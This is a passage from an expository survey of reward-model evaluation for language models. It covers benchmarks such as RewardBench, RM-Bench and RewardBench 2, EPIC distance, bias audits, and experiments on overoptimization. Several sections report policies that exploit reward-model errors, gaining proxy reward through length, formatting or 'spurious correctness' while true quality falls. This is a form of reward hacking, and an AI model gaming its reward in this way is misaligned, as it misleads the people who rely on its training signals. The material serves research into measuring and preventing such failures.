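In the recipe and contract example, the correlation between the two reward models' raw scores is only 0.12, which would give a distance of 0.66 without the first step, removing shaping. For single answers to prompts, that step amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score, which makes the two models identical and the distance zero. A distance of zero is correct for best-of-n or reinforcement learning but not for data filtering, so no single distance can suit every use. The differences it should ignore vary from one use to another.

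Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent steers around a wall to a goal. Two reward functions, one learned from reward labels and one from preference comparisons, had EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Policies trained on them earned about −5.5, close to the −5.2 earned by training on the true reward. Two others, learned from demonstrations, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned −27 and −31. The gap between the two pairs remained when the researchers moved the wall.

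Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function, Mirage, to defeat the test. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal. On transitions from an agent moving at random, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward, yet a policy trained on it scored −30. The distance rose to 0.40 only when they mixed random movement with an expert's, because the mixture reached the remote spot more often. They conclude that any black-box test of a reward model has predictive power only for the transitions it samples.

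The same condition appears in their main theorem. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the total reward under $R_A$, then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D.$$

$K$ is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more often than that transition appears in the test set. If a policy often makes transitions that are rare in the test set, $K$ is very large and the guarantee is weak.

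*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values can be inaccurate. EPIC also needs a second reward function to compare against, but for language models nobody has the true reward function, only labels on pairs of answers.

### RewardBench and accuracy on fixed pairs

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used test built from such labels. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher. The metric is accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

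The benchmark has 2,985 items in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many pairs differ in a way people can check, such as a bug in a program or an answer to a slightly different question. The original overall score also gave half weight to older preference datasets, on which disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60–70%.

ArmoRM, the model that Razin and colleagues used as their true reward, scored 89.0, the highest of the open models in the 2024 paper. Its section scores ranged from 76.8 on Chat Hard to 97.3 on Reasoning. Chat Hard includes fluent answers that miss the point of the prompt, and some reward models did worse than guessing on it, including Starling-RM-7B-alpha at 45.8.

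An average score on the safety items can hide opposite faults. For requests that could elicit dangerous answers, UltraRM-13b scored the refusal higher only 18% of the time. For harmless prompts that contain alarming words, it scored the helpful answer higher 95% of the time. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the reverse problem, scoring the refusal higher on 93% of the dangerous requests and the helpful answer higher on only 42% of the harmless ones. Filtering data with UltraRM would probably keep too many dangerous answers, while filtering with the Qwen model would probably keep too many needless refusals.

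Accuracy on fixed pairs can therefore reveal a specific fault if the items isolate it and there are enough of them. One group in Chat Hard has only 47 items, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. High accuracy shows that the model agrees with the labels on answers like those in the test. It does not show whether the model's scores are comparable across prompts or far enough apart for reinforcement learning, or how the model will score the unusual answers that a policy produces during training. Lambert and colleagues described linking benchmark scores to usefulness in RLHF as a crucial next step.

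### Style against substance in RM-Bench

A reward model can also do well on a benchmark just by recognising a strong language model's style, because benchmark builders often take the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers to most prompts, so that the two would differ in correctness but not in which model wrote them.

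One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, in which something is in two states at once. Entanglement, a link between particles, is a different idea. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence naming superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
| 2. The same sentence with "entanglement" instead | No | 4.47 |
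| 3. Answer 2 with an extra phrase about paradoxes | No | 4.66 |

A benchmark that paired answer 1 with answer 2 would mark the reward model correct, although a score gap of 0.01 implies only a 50.2% preference for answer 1 under the Bradley–Terry formula. If it paired answer 1 with answer 3, it would mark the model wrong. If a policy had written all three answers, best-of-3 would return answer 3. GRPO would convert the scores to advantages of −0.65, −0.76 and 1.41, so training would make the correct answer 1 less likely and the longer, wrong answer 3 more likely.

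RM-Bench repeats this kind of comparison systematically. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine pairings per prompt. In the three "easy" pairings the correct answer has the richer style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the incorrect answer has the richer style. A reward model that scored answers only by how rich their style is would get 100% on the easy pairings and 0% on the hard ones.

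Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall of nearly 40 reward models, had an accuracy of 89.0% on easy pairings, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard mathematics pairings, its accuracy was 28.4%. Training data probably explains part of this bias. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites evidence that the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of the pairs in public preference datasets, and that reward models exaggerate this mild imbalance.

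High accuracy on hard pairings doesn't prove better judgment, because a scorer that favored plain answers would also do well on them. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that RM-Bench scored using the model's own probabilities, got 69.4% on hard pairings but only 57.5% on easy ones.

Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried to remove the bias. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's performance on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. The new model relied less on style. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on hard pairings but fell by 14.0 on easy ones, so its overall score barely changed. A second set of weights raised the overall score by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark by 4.3. Since the weights came from RM-Bench, some of the improvement may be specific to that test.

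### Seven benchmarks compared

The 2024 benchmark RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios and adds items with several candidate answers, where the reward model succeeds only if it scores the best answer above all the others. This is closer to best-of-n sampling than comparing a single pair. Another benchmark, JudgeBench, takes its pairs from difficult tests for language models, such as programming problems, so a scorer has to work out which answer is correct.

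*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models on seven benchmarks, including both of these. The other five are RewardBench, RM-Bench, the two halves of PPE (human preferences and checkable correctness) and RewardBench 2. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The table gives the eight earlier open reward models from the Skywork comparison, followed by five of the new Skywork models.

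| Reward model | Average | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias-8B | 67.1 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 57.8 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 67.4 | 90.4 | 69.2 | 64.6 | 59.7 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | 67.1 | 90.2 | 72.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 | 56.3 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 69.1 | 93.1 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
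| LDL-Gemma-27B | 71.0 | 95.0 | 71.0 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 71.2 | 94.3 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Nemotron-70B | 71.6 | 93.9 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 73.8 | 95.1 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 85.2 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
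| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B-40M | 88.6 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 83.4 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 87.2 |

The eight earlier models rank similarly on some pairs of benchmarks but not on others. The rank correlation is 0.81 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2, where 1 would mean identical order, but only 0.17 between RewardBench and RM-Bench. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, ranks fifth on RewardBench and last on RM-Bench. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but the Skywork researchers saw a similar pattern among 31 models, whose scores on the other tests did not rise consistently as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90.

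The rankings agree much more when one model is far ahead. The last model in the table has the highest score in every column, so a developer would have chosen it using any of the seven tests.

The new model with 1.7 billion parameters also outscores the much larger INF-ORM, which has 70 billion, averaging 75.2 against 73.8. It is behind on both versions of RewardBench and ahead on the other five tests, so someone looking only at RewardBench would have missed its overall lead. Larger models still score higher when trained on the same data, with the Qwen3 versions improving from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. The Skywork researchers didn't train a 70-billion-parameter model on their data, but it would probably have done better still.

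They credit the data for most of the gain. They selected 26 million of 40 million preference pairs, using language models to label pairs based on similar examples that people had checked. In a small trial, selection by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for selection by people. Adding 12 million pairs with no selection produced a model no better than their starting model. The 40M version also used the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed.

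These scores date from 2025. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still described the Skywork-V2 models as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. That claim doesn't cover overall performance, and other models have ranked first on newer benchmarks.

### Differing preferences and long reports

Most of these benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model's scores reflect what a particular user has requested. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same question in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that answer the best choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is a request for a precise legal definition, and another is a request for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that always gives the highest score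 to the same style therefore cannot do well.

Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy on pairs, 69.97%, of 24 model configurations. It picked the best of the four answers 49.16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If its errors on the three comparisons in each item were independent, it would have picked the best answer about 34% of the time, so its mistakes tend to cluster in the same items. The large language model Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four answers, picked the best one slightly more often, 49.27% of the time.

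The Skywork model and the Qwen judge were almost equally accurate but differed much more in consistency. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways that meant the same thing and counted how often all three produced the same ranking. This happened 58% of the time with the Skywork model and 16% of the time with the Qwen judge. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and each prompt states the user's wishes openly, so the benchmark doesn't test how reward models handle preferences that people leave unstated.

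*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers unstated preferences. It uses 2,830 questions from users whose requirements were on record. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote a "chosen" answer that met those requirements and a "rejected" answer that avoided them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's requirements, giving the chosen ones between 4.84 and 4.93 out of 5 and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49.

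The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, again from Gemini-3-Flash, which may have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. In the main test, the reward models judged the answers without any information about the user. They could succeed only where the user's wishes overlapped with common ones or where the rejected answer was worse in general. Raters scored the rejected answers slightly lower for factual accuracy and helpfulness. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model could use personal information. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the input, accuracy fell. It recovered when they trained another model to turn those questions into a list of likely requirements.

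Scorers rank in yet another order on long documents. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares scorers on reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. Each of its 331 items contains two to four reports on the same question, and most reports are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The reports within an item are similar in length, so a scorer cannot succeed by favoring the longest.

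LLM judges did much better than trained reward models here. Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 78.87%, while the best conventional reward model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, averaged 63.75%. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which was far ahead on the seven earlier benchmarks, reached 61.63%, and ArmoRM reached 55.29%. Results also varied with the number of reports. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports 92% of the time but the best of three only 60%.

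The labels may favor the judges somewhat. Two language models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, first scored the answers using detailed grading criteria. Doctoral students and people with doctorates then removed the items on which they completely disagreed. A judge from the same family as a labelling model could score answers similarly, and the top scorer is a Gemini model. But Qwen and Kimi models also scored above 77%, so this cannot explain the whole gap.

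### Audits of social bias

Benchmark items about safety or quality leave out many of the values a reward model might pass on to a policy. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on existing datasets about safety, ethics and stereotypes, and studied five leading reward models in detail.

In StereoSet, one of the datasets, each item has a short context with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the anti-stereotypical continuation higher in 57% of pairs for race and 60% for religion, but in 42% for professions and 36% for gender. These opposite tendencies cancelled out in the total, which was a nearly neutral 49%. Among 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none favored the reverse.

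RewardBench scores predicted some of these results. Across 24 models, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the safety and ethics datasets, 0.56 with avoiding stereotypes about race, and 0.52 with avoiding stereotypes about religion. The correlation for gender stereotypes was −0.37, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Choosing a reward model by its RewardBench score would therefore tend to reduce stereotyping about race and religion, but would not reliably reduce it for gender.

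Two tests of the same bias can give different results. ArmoRM showed almost no gender preference on Winogender, where the two sentences in a pair differ only in their pronouns. On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, scoring the anti-stereotypical continuation higher in only 33% of pairs.

Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also penalize relevant text. InternLM2-7B favored anti-stereotypical continuations overall, but scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one 56% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, so the bias scores depend partly on the wording of the prompt. In best-of-n sampling, a model with this tendency might reject sensible answers. The researchers did not test whether policies trained on these reward models acquire the same biases.

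Christian and co-authors had reward models score answers of a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model writes at each step. Differences in length or formatting therefore cannot explain differences in scores. They traced biases in the reward models to the base models from which developers had trained them.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the link between RewardBench scores and avoiding stereotypes about race and religion came mostly from differences between families of base models, such as Llama and Gemma. The link disappeared within a family. A developer who wanted to avoid those stereotypes would therefore learn more from a reward model's base model than from its RewardBench rank.

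### Shared ancestry among public reward models

Many public reward models are closely related. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench in the Skywork-V2 comparison, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. For instance, INF-ORM-70B and Skywork-V2-Llama-8B both started from Llama 3.1 models, although they come from different developers and differ greatly in size. INF-ORM's training data derives from the preference data for the first Skywork reward models, and the Skywork team used 80,000 of those pairs as the starting point for V2.

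Reward models trained on the same data can make the same errors. The weights that Wang and colleagues calculated for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters also reduced style bias in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and to a lesser extent in a Llama model. That would be unlikely if the bias were an accident of one training run.

This weakens a check that Gleave and colleagues suggested for cases where nobody knows the true reward. They proposed grouping learned rewards by their distance from one another and trusting the larger groups more, because several methods had reached similar results. But public reward models might form a large group because they were trained on the same popular dataset. The same problem arises when a developer trains a policy with one public reward model and evaluates it with another.

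The size of the effect depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. If each is right on 90% of pairs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, their shared verdict is still right only 90% of the time. Developers can estimate where a real pair falls between these extremes by counting the benchmark items that both models get wrong. Ordinary leaderboards of average scores do not show this count.

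## Experiments that use the same reward models to select answers and to train

To test whether benchmark results hold in practice, researchers use reward models to select answers or train policies, then judge the results by something other than the reward model's own scores. Many of these experiments use small policies and a stronger model in place of human judges.

### The 2022 overoptimization curves

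In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized against the same reward models using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Because human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called them the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the pairs. They optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

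The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as the recurring shape of RLHF training runs. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

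Here $\beta$ is a fitted number, not the weight of the KL penalty, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. In the best-of-n curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The peaks are where the slopes are zero:

$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

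Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, $d$ is 3 and the gold reward has fallen to 0.75, although the selected answers have higher proxy scores than those at the peak. A better proxy with $\beta = 0.125$ would double both the peak gold reward and the $d$ at which it occurs.

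The logarithm in the reinforcement-learning curve makes the decline more gradual. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7, and is still 1.23 when $d = 4$. The formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope approaches infinity there.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. They report that it predicted the new results accurately, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data.

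Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also overoptimized at a much larger divergence. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from an already changed policy, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Knowing a safe KL budget for one method is therefore little help in choosing one for the other.

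Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward for the same rise in proxy score, but its gold reward peaked higher. But in the WebGPT experiment, people preferred best-of-n's answers, so neither method is better in every setting.

Larger proxies and more preference data both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data didn't help, while four times as much new data did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

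### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score rises by some amount, the expected gold reward rises by that amount times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the expected gold reward rises by 1 for every rise of 2 in the proxy score. More noise makes the gain smaller but never negative. The proxy's errors must therefore have some other pattern. For example, the proxy may score a rare kind of bad answer far too highly, and the policy may produce such answers only after long optimization.

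Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out which errors do the most damage. They assume that the proxy gives the same overall spread of scores as the true reward but may put the answers in the wrong order. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile by proxy score and $t(u)$ its percentile by true quality, both from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's answers. After ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy's win rate against the starting policy is

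$$\frac{\int_0^1 t(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}.$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives far more weight to answers with high proxy scores. With $\beta = 0.02$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.9, a perfect reward model gives a win rate of 98%. A reward model that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly and reverses the order of the rest gives a win rate of 97%, although it ranks only 19% of random pairs correctly. One that reverses the order of the top half and ranks the bottom half correctly gives a win rate of only 52%, although it ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. This helps explain how a reward model can do well on a benchmark of ordinary answers and still train a bad policy.

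Very good answers are rare among a policy's own samples, and a reward model trained on answers from stronger models may learn to recognise those models' style. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write a list of criteria for each prompt and refine it by comparing pairs of strong answers. A smaller model scored each new answer by checking which criteria it met. They used these scores to train Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B model. Refining the criteria with several diverse pairs of very good answers raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions and from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions.

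GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the answers. This deliberate choice removes any disagreement between the training signal and the judge. The health result has some independent support, because the score on HealthBench, which uses expert-written criteria, rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple relationship between the amount of preference data and the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

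$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ term limits how far the policy can move. The other term comes from the number of relevant answers in the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

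If the limit grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, increasing $M$ from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%. The KL budget should grow with $\log M$, because a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and made as many as 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It held for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which gives more weight to a policy's high-scoring answers. A full PPO run can depart from that ideal reweighting, so the law may not fit PPO results as closely.

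### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead of a simulated gold reward. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 human preferences and a separate set of answers whose correctness a program can check. To learn which benchmark scores matter, they used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

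The untrained model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scored answer ("chosen") with one from a random position in that reward model's ranking ("rejected"), using the same position for all nine. They then trained one policy on each set of pairs with DPO. The nine policies received 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.

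| Reward model | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval | Accuracy on checkable answers | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 69% | 68% |
| Athene-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 62% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 60% | 44% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 64% | 74% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 61% | 54% |
| *None (original Llama model)* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | |
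| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 61% | 52% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56% | 59% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 63% | 58% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 61% | 49% |

The best policy scored 38 points above the original model, which means that people would prefer the best policy's answer about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced a clear improvement. Another four produced policies that scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Size did not predict the results, since the largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy.

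Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these results. For example, OffsetBias-8B scores 89 and the two Skywork models score about 93 and 94, but OffsetBias produced a better policy than either. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the finding applies only to differences among high-scoring models.

The best predictor was accuracy on PPE's human preferences, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weakness. But with only nine cases, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of measures and topics, so the highest correlation is probably partly luck.

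PPE also tested the reward models as evaluators by having them rank 20 well-known language models. How closely a reward model's ranking matched the human ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it. A reward model can rank language models correctly by averaging over thousands of answers, while DPO depends on the reward model ranking individual pairs of answers correctly.

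Using the reward models to select answers gave different results again. On programming problems, several began to pick worse answers as the number of candidates rose towards 32. InternLM2-7B was right on only 44% of code pairs, worse than guessing, but the policy trained with it came third in human voting. A developer could reasonably have used it to label chat data but not to choose between programs.

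Frick and colleagues trained all nine policies from the same starting model, using DPO on a fixed set of answers. They warn that PPO, which keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score, may need a reward model with different qualities.

### RewardBench 2 and the lineage problem

Malik and colleagues compared best-of-n with PPO directly. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

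- **Factuality** tests whether the reward model notices false statements.
- **Precise instruction following** uses exact constraints, such as answering without the letter "u".
- **Math** has correct and incorrect solutions to questions from real users.
- **Safety** tests when to refuse a request and when to comply.
- **Focus** pairs a relevant answer with ones that drift off the topic.
- **Ties** has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

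In the first five domains, the reward model must give the one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The overall score is the average over the six domains.

For the selection test, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly documented chat model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score, so the benchmark predicted best-of-16 performance well. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model mattered less. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for a developer with a strong model.

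The training test used each of 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows eight of the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so scores should only be compared within a column.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
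| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

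Nine reward models from the Tulu family were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the nine policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark could identify very bad reward models, such as those trained on deliberately flipped labels. Above a moderate benchmark score, higher scores brought no visible benefit in training, although they still improved best-of-16 results.

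By contrast, the three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. The highest-scoring reward model improved the policy by just 0.4 points, even though Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

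The researchers attribute the drop to a difference in lineage, meaning the chain of models that the reward model and the policy were each trained from. The difference was small by ordinary standards, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. The comparison is fairly clean, because some pairs of runs used the same preference data and differed mainly in the reward model's starting model. But the finding comes from only three reward models and one policy. The researchers used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, so they didn't test more distant families.

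The experiment doesn't establish why lineage matters. In a separate test, reward models slightly favored the writing of the model they were trained from, so a Llama-based reward model may have rewarded Tulu for the wrong features. Low reward variance on Tulu's answers is another possible cause. Prompts also mattered, since the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

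Malik and colleagues advise developers who want to run PPO not to use a leading reward model's checkpoint directly, but to train their own with the same preference data and settings, starting from a model in the policy's own lineage. In the table, starting from Tulu instead of Llama with the Tulu and Skywork data lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 72.9 to 67.9 but raised the PPO result from 54.5 to 60.4. For best-of-n, the Llama-based checkpoint was the better choice and needed no retraining.

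### Equal accuracy, opposite training results

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among scorers that write out a judgment. They compared RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as an LLM judge. The two were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, scoring 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2 in a pairwise format, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human preferences. Each then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

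Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the scorers' reasons. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A scorer correctly prefers a kind reply to a cold one, but only because the kind reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. They use the term "spurious correctness" for correct verdicts with the wrong reasons, and measure it as a share of all correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B.

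Rewarding a scorer for correct verdicts alone can make the problem worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its rate of spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their method, R-Align, rewards a scorer only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. The table gives average scores on eight tests for Qwen3-8B policies trained with different versions of the 14-billion-parameter scorer.

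| Scorer | Average after training |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B without extra training | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 61.7 |

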